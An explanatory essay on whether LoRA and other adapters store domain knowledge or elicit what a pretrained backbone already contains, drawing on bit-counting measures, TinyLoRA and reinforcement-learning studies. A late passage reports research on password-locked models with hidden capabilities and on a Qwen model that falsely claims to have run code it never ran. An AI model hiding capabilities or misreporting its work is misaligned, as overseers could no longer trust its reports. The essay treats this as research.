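# Do Adapters and LoRA Modules Hold Domain Knowledge or Only Elicit the Backbone's?

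## What adapters are, and what it means to hold or to elicit a competence

An adapter is a small set of weights that engineers train on top of a large neural network while leaving the network's own weights unchanged. Adapters take little computation to train, and they fit a general model to a particular job, such as answering medical questions, writing database queries or predicting a property of a protein. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). When an adapted model does its job well, the competence may come from the adapter, which was trained on the specialised data, or from the large network, which may already have contained nearly everything the job required. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes. The answer matters to anyone who wants to add a competence to a model by attaching an adapter, or to take one away by removing the adapter.

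### The backbone and the small addition

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying it, layer after layer, by large matrices of numbers called weights. In a language model, pretraining sets the weights by adjusting them over a large body of text so that the model better predicts each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines.

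Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a much smaller and narrower dataset. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, so each new task produces another model as large as the original. Adapter methods freeze the pretrained weights, called the backbone, and train only the weights they add. *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for such methods, writes the frozen weights as Θ and the added ones as Φ. Training looks for the Φ that minimises the error of the combined model. This objective does not distinguish an adapter that stores a fact from one that only elicits a fact the backbone already stores, because both lower the error.

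Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) introduced an early adapter design for language models in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*. They inserted small modules into each layer of BERT, a text model. Each module reduces a layer's *d* numbers to a much smaller *m*, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to *d* numbers and adds it to the module's input. A module has 2*md* + *d* + *m* weights. These start close to zero, so the module initially passes its input through almost unchanged. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the adapted models averaged 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with trained weights equal to 3.6% of the model per task.

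LoRA does without the extra layer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave a weight matrix W as it is and add to it a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Suppose W takes d_in numbers and returns d_out. Then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The input passes through W and, in parallel, through A, which compresses it to r numbers, and B, which expands those to d_out. The layer scales the result by the constant α/r and adds it to W's output. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the backbone.

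The number r is the rank. BA is a sum of r terms, each of which responds to one direction in the input and shifts the output along one direction. A rank-1 update can therefore shift a layer's output along only one line, however large the matrix is.

In a LoRA adapter, A has r·d_in weights and B has r·d_out, for a total of r(d_in + d_out) per adapted matrix. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, the adapter has 16 × 8192 = 131,072 trained weights, or 0.78% of the matrix's 16,777,216. Hu and colleagues used an even smaller proportion with GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. By adapting two of the matrices in each attention layer at rank 4, they cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On translating questions into database queries, a LoRA with 4.7 million weights reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning.

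Adapters are small, but they have room to store information, and whether a given adapter uses that room has to be tested. At 16 bits per weight, those 131,072 weights occupy about 262 kilobytes, for one matrix out of the hundreds in a large model. Some adapters are much larger. At rank 256 on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, Thinking Machines counted 0.70 billion adapter weights, not far below the 774 million in the large version of GPT-2, a complete language model. The same study found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, but learns less efficiently once the data exceed the adapter's capacity.

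### Held and elicited

An adapter *holds* a competence if it stores the information the competence needs, so that somebody with only the backbone would have to teach it again. An adapter *elicits* a competence if the backbone already contains it and the adapter supplies the small amount of information that makes it accessible. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction about training, between teaching a capability and eliciting one.

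Their illustration of eliciting is the prompt "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all acceptable replies. A model that can add may still give the wrong kind of reply, and one worked example is enough to show it which kind the task calls for, without teaching it any arithmetic. A model that cannot add gains very little from the same example.

Whether an adapter holds a competence or elicits it depends on the adapter and backbone together, not on the task alone. Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a later task that had required teaching began to look like elicitation, even though the task itself was unchanged.

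Holding and eliciting are also two ends of a scale, and one adapter can fall at different points on it for different facts. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained a rank-64 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the identifier codes of 800 medical terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalogue. Before training, they sampled 50 answers per term from the bare model and counted a fact as latent if at least one answer was correct. The codes have seven digits, so a correct answer is unlikely by luck. The adapted model first produced the latent facts after 2.9 passes through the data on average, and the others after 11.4. Among the latent facts, those that the bare model got right in at least a tenth of the samples took 1.0 pass, and the rest took 3.4.

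By the end the model had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the rest. So a single adapter had drawn out some facts that the backbone partly contained and stored many more that had not shown up in 50 samples. The split is rough, since some of those facts might have shown up in 500 samples. But the gap between the two percentages is what one would expect if backbones contain facts to varying degrees.

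### Why a low score from the bare backbone settles nothing

The obvious test is to remove the adapter and test the backbone alone on the task. A high score shows that the adapter was not needed, but a low score is compatible with the adapter either holding the competence or only eliciting it. Donoway and colleagues make the more general point that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical in a model's performance before it is given examples or further training.

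For example, the bare Llama model's most probable answer was correct for 22 of the 800 medical terms, or 2.8%, when it was tested on their codes. That figure does not distinguish the facts that took three passes to bring out from those that took eleven.

Grade-school mathematics gives a starker example. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained models on a standard set of word problems. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of them. Adding 4,358 bits, roughly half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. That is too little data to contain both grade-school mathematics and the English needed to read the problems. They also tried to adapt a network of 7 billion weights with random values and no pretraining. The best score they could get from it was 1.1%,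 against 67.6% from the pretrained version of the same network. A poor mathematics score before adaptation would not have shown how much the two networks differed.

The useful question about a backbone is how much one must add to it before it succeeds. This amount is harder to measure than a score, and most of the disagreement about adapters is about how to measure it.

### What removing an adapter guarantees

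Detaching an adapter removes the term (α/r)BA and leaves W. Training never altered W, so the result is exactly the original backbone. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which reports on LoRA adapters trained on a small French-only model, notes that the base model stays bit-for-bit identical.

This holds as long as the adapter stays separate. Hu and colleagues point out that one can also merge it into the backbone, storing W + BA as a single matrix to save computation, and recover W later by subtracting BA. The subtraction is mathematically exact, but computers round, and many deployed models store weights in as few as 4 bits. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports that after an ordinary merge into 4-bit weights, the original weights cannot be recovered from the merged file, because different original values have been rounded to the same code. Keeping a copy of the backbone avoids this problem. Merging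 at such low precision can also damage the adapter. In the system described in *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026), only 18% of the adapter's effect on the model's output scores survived merging, and the system instead runs the adapter in parallel with a read-only backbone.

Cleanly removing an adapter removes the influence of its training data, so the backbone behaves exactly as it would if those data had never been collected. This guarantee is strong, but it does not limit what can still be elicited from the backbone. Anything that could be reached from W with little effort before the adapter existed can still be reached with the same effort.

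A company might train an adapter on confidential chemistry records and later detach it, which removes the records from the model. If the adapter held the chemistry, the skill is lost too, and recovering it requires comparable data and more training. If the adapter only elicited chemistry that the backbone had learned in pretraining, a good prompt or a few public examples may restore the skill for someone who never saw the records. In the medical-codes experiment, both would happen. Detaching that LoRA would return the model to the 22 codes it gave correctly before training, but sampling the bare model 50 times per term could still turn up the latent ones, mixed in with wrong guesses.

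### Where the dispute comes from

The view that fine-tuning mostly elicits existing competence is called the superficial alignment hypothesis, a name from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning selects the format and style in which the model uses them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues argued for it after fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Human judges found the model's answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the strongest model, in 43% of comparisons.

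The experiment involved no adapter, but it supports the hypothesis because a thousand examples cannot have contained the knowledge behind good answers on subjects they never touched. How far the conclusion extends is unclear, since judges who compare helpful-sounding answers reward style, which the hypothesis says fine-tuning can supply. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show superficial methods working to a certain degree, without measuring what share of the change is superficial. Other critics took the hypothesis to predict that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance, and found that on many tasks they do not. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer by including the target score in the definition. In their version, a small addition to a pretrained model is enough to reach a high score on many hard tasks,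 though perhaps not the highest. This version survives the objection but no longer covers the final gains in performance.

The case for the other side appeared two years before *LIMA*, in a footnote to the LoRA paper. Hu and colleagues had found, to their surprise, that rank 1 did about as well as rank 64 on the two tasks they checked, but they warned against generalising from this. If the new task were in a different language from the one used in pretraining, they wrote, retraining the whole model could certainly beat LoRA with a small rank. The backbone would have no knowledge of the language for an adapter to elicit, and changing a few directions per matrix would not be enough to add it.

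They did not run the experiment, and recent work only comes near it. *LLiMba* (2026) adapted a 3-billion-weight model to Sardinian. Raising the rank to 256 added four to five points of BLEU, a score for translation quality, when translating into Sardinian, which fits the footnote. But the model had first been given continued pretraining on Sardinian text, and from that starting point all three LoRA adapters beat full fine-tuning at translating into Sardinian. A restricted update was an advantage once the language was in the backbone. Sardinian is also a Romance language, so a model that knows some Italian or Spanish already has some relevant knowledge.

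Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation*, trained LoRA variants on a frozen model across 200 languages. The adapters reliably improved the model's prediction of translated text but consistently worsened its reading comprehension. An adapter can evidently fit the surface of a language without improving the model's ability to use it. The French-only model of *Right Tool, Right Job* looks closer to a literal test of the footnote's claim, since its adapters had to handle task data in English. Doubling the rank from 8 to 16 brought no consistent gain, and translating the data into French barely changed the average over five tasks. But both ranks are small, and the claim is about the gap between a small rank and full retraining, so it remains plausible and largely untested in its original form.

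Several other kinds of evidence bear on the question more directly. Counting the bits that an adaptation supplies can show that an update was too small to have carried the competence. In the extreme case, where training a handful of weights is enough, the backbone must have supplied nearly everything. Teaching adapters facts that no backbone could contain shows how much they can hold. Moving an adapter to another backbone, or disabling either part, can show which of them the competence depends on. Inspecting the trained weights can reveal whether an update strengthens directions already present in W or introduces new ones. Protein models allow a comparison between backbones that saw the relevant sequences in pretraining and backbones that saw only text. Libraries of adapters test whether separately trained competences can be combined like stored parts. Attempts to recover a competence after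 detaching its adapter measure how much of it is still recoverable.

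## Measuring how many bits an adaptation supplies

The 35-megabyte adapter that Hu and colleagues trained for GPT-3 contains 280 million bits. That is the most the adapter can hold, and the task may have needed fewer. Researchers have proposed two main ways to count the bits a task needs. Excess description length counts them as the model trains, and task complexity is the length of the shortest program that gets the backbone to do the task.

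### Counting bits during training

A language model gives every possible answer a probability. If two people share a model, one can send the other the correct answer in −log₂ p bits, where p is the model's probability for that answer. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 0.93 takes about 0.1. This code length is the loss that training minimises, so a log of training losses is also a record of code lengths.

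Donoway and colleagues explain their measure with an example. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have the same one. Sending the weights could take billions of bits, but Bob already has the original model, the training inputs and the exact training recipe. He lacks only the correct answers, or labels. Alice encodes the first label using the original model's probabilities and sends it. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. Alice encodes the second label using the updated model, and so on. After the last label, Bob can run any further passes through the data without extra bits and reproduce her model exactly. Statisticians call this scheme prequential coding.

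The total cost is the sum of the losses, each taken just before the model trains on that example. Part of this total reflects uncertainty that training never removes. If the finished model has an average loss of L on test examples, it would still need L bits for each new label. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts that part:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th example before the update, and n is the number of examples.

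Suppose two models are trained on a task with 1,000 labels, and both start with a loss of 1 bit per label and end with 0.1. If the first model's loss drops to 0.1 after five examples, Alice sends 5 × 1 + 995 × 0.1 = 104.5 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits leaves an EDL of 4.5 bits. If the second model's loss falls evenly over all 1,000 examples, it averages 0.55, so Alice sends about 550 bits and the EDL is about 450. The second model therefore absorbed about 100 times as much information as the first. We would expect this difference if the first model could already do the task and the second had to learn it.

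Total EDL can mislead when training stops early. After 100 examples the quick model's EDL is still 4.5 bits, and the slow model's is about the same, although its loss has fallen only to 0.91. EDL should therefore be compared with the improvement that came with it. Donoway and colleagues also track how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. For the quick model it falls from 0.9 bits with five examples to 0.0045 with 1,000, because the later examples add nothing. For the slow model it rises from 0.045 bits with 100 examples to 0.45 with 1,000. They treat a curve that falls from the start as a sign of elicitation and one that first rises as a sign of teaching.

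They derive the rising curve from a simplified task with K separate concepts, each of which the model learns from one example. With few examples, most test questions involve concepts the model has not seen, so its test loss barely improves. As the examples cover more concepts, EDL per example rises, until most new examples repeat concepts the model already knows. The peak comes at about 1.8 times K examples, or roughly 180 for 100 concepts.

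The training recipe affects all these numbers. If a learning rate set too low had made the quick model take 50 examples instead of five, its EDL would have been 45 bits, with the same backbone, data and final loss. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as genuine, since some recipes extract information more efficiently than others. But EDL values are therefore comparable only under the same recipe, and poor training can make a competence the backbone already had look as if it was taught. So far, the measure covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers.

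### What excess description length leaves out

Suppose a coin flip decides every label. A model can memorise 1,000 such labels, but each new one still takes 1 bit to encode. Alice sends 1,000 bits, and the finished model's remaining uncertainty about 1,000 new labels is also 1,000 bits, so the EDL is zero. Random labels are therefore a useful control, because a clearly positive EDL must come from a real pattern in the data.

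It also means that EDL can miss much of what an adapter stores. An adapter that has memorised 1,000 arbitrary facts has an EDL near zero if the test asks about other facts. The medical codes in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment are close to this case, since knowing the codes of 400 terms would help little in predicting another term's code. Measuring how many bits an adapter can store per weight, whether or not they generalise, requires a different kind of experiment, such as those in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026).

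EDL can also be small when an adapter learns about rare inputs, because it averages over the whole test distribution. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs contributes only 0.01 bits per example. An adapter that learned to recognise one rare disease could therefore have a tiny EDL on a general medical test, even if the backbone had no knowledge of the disease.

Answer format can also distort the curve. If a test expects "The answer is 7" and the model writes an essay, the first few examples will lower the loss sharply without improving the model's arithmetic. EDL per example may then fall at first and rise only later, when the model starts to learn the arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that give the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand. Otherwise, an experimenter who stopped early could conclude that training had elicited a skill when the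 model had only learned a format.

EDL also quantifies cases like "What is 2 + 2?", in which one example shows a model which kind of reply to give. If the model could interpret the task in eight equally likely ways, each predicting a different answer, the correct answer has probability 1/8 and takes 3 bits to encode. Training on that example leaves only one interpretation, which the model can apply to every later input.

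### Tests on real models

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applies EDL to models of several families and sizes, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. A few bits in a single example often unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

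In a preview of these experiments, Donoway and colleagues list Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-weight model named after TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When they shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts. Teaching a model multiplication beforehand made a later task look like elicitation and cut that task's information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This reduction is the best evidence that EDL tracks the knowledge already in the backbone, because it was measured for the same task, whereas a hard task might need more bits than an easy one for many other reasons.

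*Bits That Count* also uses EDL per trained weight to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. According to Donoway and colleagues, LoRA falls behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight when the task elicits a competence, and at 1 bit or more when the task teaches one. A rank-16 adapter on a single 4096 by 4096 matrix has 131,072 weights, so it would fall behind at about 1,300 to 13,000 bits for elicitation and at least 131,000 bits for teaching.

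It seems odd that an adapter reaches its limit sooner when it has less to store. Donoway and colleagues explain that elicited tasks leave little new structure to encode. That accounts for the small number of bits, but less clearly for why full fine-tuning does better beyond that point, and they say the theoretical basis of the thresholds remains open. The gap between the thresholds also limits their use for prediction. A task that requires 0.5 bits per weight is well past the limit for elicitation but safely below the one for teaching, so one must first know which kind of task it is. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* relates a different measure, the number of trained weights, directly to the share of performance that training recovers.

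### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues start from a target score instead of a training run. They define a task T by a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task, C(T), is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score. If the program may also use the weights θ of a backbone, the length of the shortest one is C(T | θ). The difference is the information that the backbone contains about the task:

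I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ)

In a made-up example, the shortest program that solves 70% of a set of school mathematics problems is 10 billion bits long, but only 1 million bits long if it can use the backbone. The backbone then contains 9.999 billion bits of what the task requires. An adapter has to hold at most the remaining 1 million bits and can elicit the rest from the backbone.

Nobody can compute either length in general. Nobody even has a good estimate of C(T), because the shortest program that solves school mathematics without a pretrained model is unknown. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on C(T | θ) instead of measuring I(T; θ). They build programs that are as short as they can manage and test how well each one scores. A program's length includes its Python script and any data the script loads, but not general-purpose software libraries.

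They build these programs in three ways. Some contain a compressed prompt, with instructions or worked examples that go before each question. Others contain compressed training examples, on which the program fine-tunes the backbone before it answers any questions. This is close to Alice's message to Bob, except that the program must include the inputs as well as the labels, and the whole message counts toward its length, not just the excess. The rest contain the weights of a trained LoRA, usually at 16 bits per weight.

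The prompts gave the best scores for very short programs, the training examples for medium ones, and the adapters only for the longest. A LoRA file is evidently a bulky way to store an adaptation. The rank-16 adapter for a single matrix takes 2.1 million bits at 16 bits per weight, more than many of the complete programs in the experiment. Anyone with the backbone, the training data and the recipe can rebuild the adapter, so it cannot contain more information about the task than the data and recipe supply, however large its file.

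The experiments used the open models SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. On translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3 from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. The script for running the unadapted model takes 2,952 bits, so the adaptation added only about 1,000. By the same count, the adaptation accounts for about 1,400 bits of the 4,358-bit program that brought the larger Olmo3 to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics.

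Further gains required much longer programs. A program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, raised the same model's score to 78.4%. It was roughly 275 times as long for another six percentage points, and even the longest programs did not do substantially better. Still, 151 kilobytes is tiny compared with the models' pretraining data, which run to terabytes.

### The same task on different backbones

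Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on random, pretrained and post-trained versions of two models. Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant through further fine-tuning and often reinforcement learning. The mathematics scores of 1.1% and 67.6% given earlier came from the random and pretrained versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo3. On instruction following, the random version scored 26.6% and the pretrained one 68.5%. The random version presumably scored that high because a model can satisfy some instructions by accident.

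But the pretrained version needed a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million bits (3 megabytes) to reach its best instruction-following score. For the post-trained model, programs longer than 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, made little difference. So a competence can depend almost entirely on the backbone and still take megabytes to bring out. A program of that size can also hold new information, and some of what it supplied may have been missing from the pretrained model.

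The largest figure is for SmolLM3, whose mathematics score did not level off until 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. This is probably a very loose upper bound, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for figures in megabytes. It is about the size of the model's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, which suggests that the best program simply stored a fully retrained model. The same paper puts its largest dataset at 3 × 10⁷ bits. If a program could rebuild the retrained weights from that dataset and the training recipe, it would need less than a thousandth as many bits.

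Another reason post-training so sharply reduced the number of bits needed is that both models' post-training data included the training sets for the mathematics and instruction-following tests, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out. Part of the adaptation had therefore already taken place. An adapter trained on a post-trained model may seem to elicit everything because an earlier stage of training already supplied most of the bits.

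Compressing adapters directly also shows that the number of bits needed to adapt to a dataset depends on the backbone. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters for three datasets on seven backbones, compressed each adapter to a range of sizes, and recorded the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement in test loss. Tagging figures in financial reports needed the fewest bits on six of the backbones, but mathematics needed fewer on Qwen2.5-7B. The exact figures also depend on the compression method.

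One of their results is a reason not to treat these bit counts as a measure of what the backbone lacked. Keeping 90% of the adapter's mathematics gain took 0.41 bits per adapter weight on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised in mathematics. The specialised model may have needed more because the target is relative to each adapter's own gain, however small, and a model already good at mathematics may have only small and intricate improvements left to make.

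David and colleagues also trained adapters on deliberately spoiled data, in which each mathematics question kept its correct final answer but was given the worked reasoning of a different question. The resulting adapter lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on grade-school problems from 77.6% to 23.7%. After heavy compression, the same adapter raised the score above the backbone's own, to 82.9%. A version cut down to rank 1, with one bit per value, still reached 81.4%. Making the update smaller accounted for much of the recovery, but not all of it. Mismatched reasoning can hardly have taught the model to reason, so the competence must have come mostly from the backbone, and most of what the full adapter contained interfered with it.

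### Scores that keep rising with more data

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found evidence for the objection that a few examples do not bring a model to its best performance. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on datasets of up to 10,000 examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples, so each tenfold increase in data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. A backbone that started ahead of another stayed ahead as the data grew, which fits the view that pretraining matters a great deal.

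They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Training on about 100 examples removed most of the formatting errors, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept declining with more data. They also compared training on 1,000 general examples from *LIMA* with training on 1,000 mathematics examples. The *LIMA* model solved 14.7% of the grade-school problems, and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o judged the *LIMA* model's answers better overall in 84.4% of cases. This is a serious problem for evidence that rests on such preferences, including the original case for the hypothesis.

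The rising scores are harder to interpret, because later examples may have taught the models to reason or made their existing reasoning more reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues counted examples, not bits, so their curves can't distinguish these explanations, but the trend in EDL per example might. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured program lengths and found a similar pattern, in which scores keep rising but each further gain takes a longer program. The two groups therefore differ mainly over how high a score the hypothesis predicts.

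Raghavendra and colleagues give a stronger example, because the backbone could not have known the answers. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended, and fine-tuned the model on the events. Its accuracy on questions that required a further step of reasoning rose from 12% to 37%. A version first trained on multi-step questions about older facts went from 27% to 55%. They conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge, but the gains of 25 and 28 points are nearly equal. The earlier training seems mainly to have raised the second model's starting accuracy. Both versions still had to get the news itself from fine-tuning.

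## Experiments that change very few parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on school mathematics after training just 13 parameters, or weights. At 16 bits each, these take up 26 bytes, which is far too little to hold school mathematics, so if the scores really rose, the backbone must have supplied nearly everything. By contrast, a model can learn last month's news only from its training data.

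The argument works only if the count includes every bit that depends on the task. Suppose an experimenter changed ten weights, but chose them by searching 8 billion for the ten that worked best. Naming one weight among 8 billion takes about 33 bits, so the choice alone could store some 330 bits about the task. Choosing the weights at random avoids this.

### Training a random handful of weights

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and eight other researchers trained small numbers of randomly chosen parameters in pretrained models. They measured how much this closed the gap between a model's pretrained score and its score after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. A logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters trained and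 the share of the gap closed. The share rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off as the score approaches that of full fine-tuning. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model families and sizes.

A hundred parameters occupy 1,600 bits, so where they closed half the gap, almost all of that improvement must have come from the backbone. This agrees with the low excess description lengths that *Bits That Count* found for elicited tasks. The evidence is weaker for the rest of the gap, because ten thousand parameters occupy 20 kilobytes, enough to store a fair number of facts. But these counts are upper bounds on the number of parameters needed, since a better choice of parameters might achieve the same results with fewer.

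*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* found that a few good demonstrations are often enough to recover a capability that researchers know is present because they hid it behind a password. The opposite control is to check that a small update fails when the backbone has nothing to elicit. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, ran controls of this kind, though for behaviours rather than skills. They trained a random share of a LoRA adapter's weights on examples of one behaviour at a time. One of their models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, but only after unusual prompts. A large search by other researchers had found no prompt that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When 5% of the adapter was trained, the false claims reached 64%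 of the level that training the whole adapter produced, while the other two behaviours were at 0%. This difference disappeared when the whole adapter was trained, and the model learned none of the behaviours when the share was too small.

Kane and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma 3 to express distress, which it already tends to do in long conversations, and to answer English questions in Greek. Distress required 5% of the adapter, and Greek required at least 25%. Gemma must already have known Greek, because such a short training run cannot teach a language. The number of parameters needed therefore depends on how unusual a behaviour is for the model, as well as on what the model knows. A tiny update that works is good evidence of elicitation, but the backbone may have the competence even if a tiny update fails.

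### How TinyLoRA gets down to 13 parameters

Even at rank 1, the lowest possible rank, an ordinary LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights. Morris and colleagues designed a smaller adapter, TinyLoRA, which builds its update from the backbone's own matrices.

It starts from the singular value decomposition, a standard way to take a matrix apart:

W ≈ UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the input, and the columns of U are directions in the output. Σ lists how strongly W connects each input direction to its partner in the output. TinyLoRA keeps only the r strongest pairs, and Morris and colleagues settled on r = 2 after finding that larger values made the results worse. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, freezes U, Σ and V and trains a small r by r matrix R between them:

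W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

With r = 2, R has four entries, which set how much each of the two input directions contributes to each of the two output directions. TinyLoRA makes R out of u fixed random matrices, P₁ to P_u, and trains only the amount of each:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

If u is 1, each matrix needs one trained number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the main experiments, has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, for a total of 196 trained numbers. Sharing the same v across a group of matrices reduces this total. With n layers, m matrices per layer and n_tie matrices per group, the total is nmu/n_tie. Groups of about 15 matrices reduce it to 13, and one group containing every matrix reduces it to 1.

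The rest of the update contains no information about the task, because U, Σ and V come from the backbone and the P matrices are random. Morris and colleagues did keep the best of seven learning rates at each size, but that choice adds less than 3 bits. Training can only strengthen, weaken or mix the directions that each matrix already uses most.

### What 13 parameters changed

Morris and colleagues trained mainly with reinforcement learning (RL) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The model wrote four solutions to each of 7,500 problems, a program checked the final answers, and training made correct solutions more probable and wrong ones less probable. The model scored 91% on test problems with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters.

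They also used RL on about 8,500 harder problems and tested the model on six collections. The table gives the scores on three of these and the average over all six, in per cent.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

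On these figures, 13 parameters gave 66% of the improvement that full training gave, and 196 parameters gave 87%.

The starting scores are less certain than the final ones. The paper's table lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, but its text gives 76%. Training the 13 parameters adds 15 points if the model started at 76%, but only about 3 if it started at 88.2%. The 83% from SFT is either a gain of 7 points or a loss of about 5. The 76% in the text may be an error, because the paper also lists 76.0% for a smaller Qwen model with 3 billion weights.

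Morris and colleagues took the scores for no training and full training from an earlier project, SimpleRL. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models from that project and describe them as trained directly from pretrained Qwen models, with no instruction tuning in between. The 40.3 average may therefore come from a different starting model than the instruction-tuned one that received the 13 parameters. If so, some of the 9.8 points came from the instruction tuning.

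A later rerun gives independent support, at least for Qwen. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) trained TinyLoRA with RL on two pretrained Qwen models and, with u = 4, found gains of up to 8.5 points on MATH-500 in average accuracy over four sampled answers. When the model always gave its most probable answer, its accuracy started higher and had less room to improve. A tiny update may therefore work partly by making the model more consistent.

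Morris and colleagues suggest, in line with the superficial alignment hypothesis, that the model only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. A longer solution gives the backbone more steps in which to compute. A few parameters may be enough for this change, but the backbone still carries out every step.

### How much information reinforcement learning supplies

Thinking Machines had already argued that RL should need very little adapter capacity. Policy gradient, the usual RL method for language models, raises the probability of an answer whose reward is above average and lowers it when the reward is below average. The model wrote the answer itself, so the only outside information is the reward, which carries at most one bit if it can only be right or wrong. SFT supplies roughly one bit per token, or about a thousand bits for a thousand-token solution.

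In one experiment, Thinking Machines used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 answers each. The rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, far less than a rank-1 LoRA can store in its 3 million weights. This LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on these problems and on GSM8K. Thinking Machines chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what RL contributed. In another run, with a Qwen3 model and a larger dataset, LoRAs of several ranks learned at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning.

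One bit per answer is an upper limit. If a model is right 90% of the time, each reward carries 0.47 bits on average, and if it is never right, the rewards carry no information. The limit may apply only to policy gradients, since other kinds of RL could extract more information from each attempt.

Morris and colleagues made three passes over the GSM8K training problems, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, and the 13 trained parameters could store only 208 of them. That is about 0.03 bits per problem, far too little to memorise the answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to turn this idea into a mathematical guarantee. If few different updates are possible, one that does well on many training problems is unlikely to have done so by luck and should do nearly as well on new problems of the same kind.

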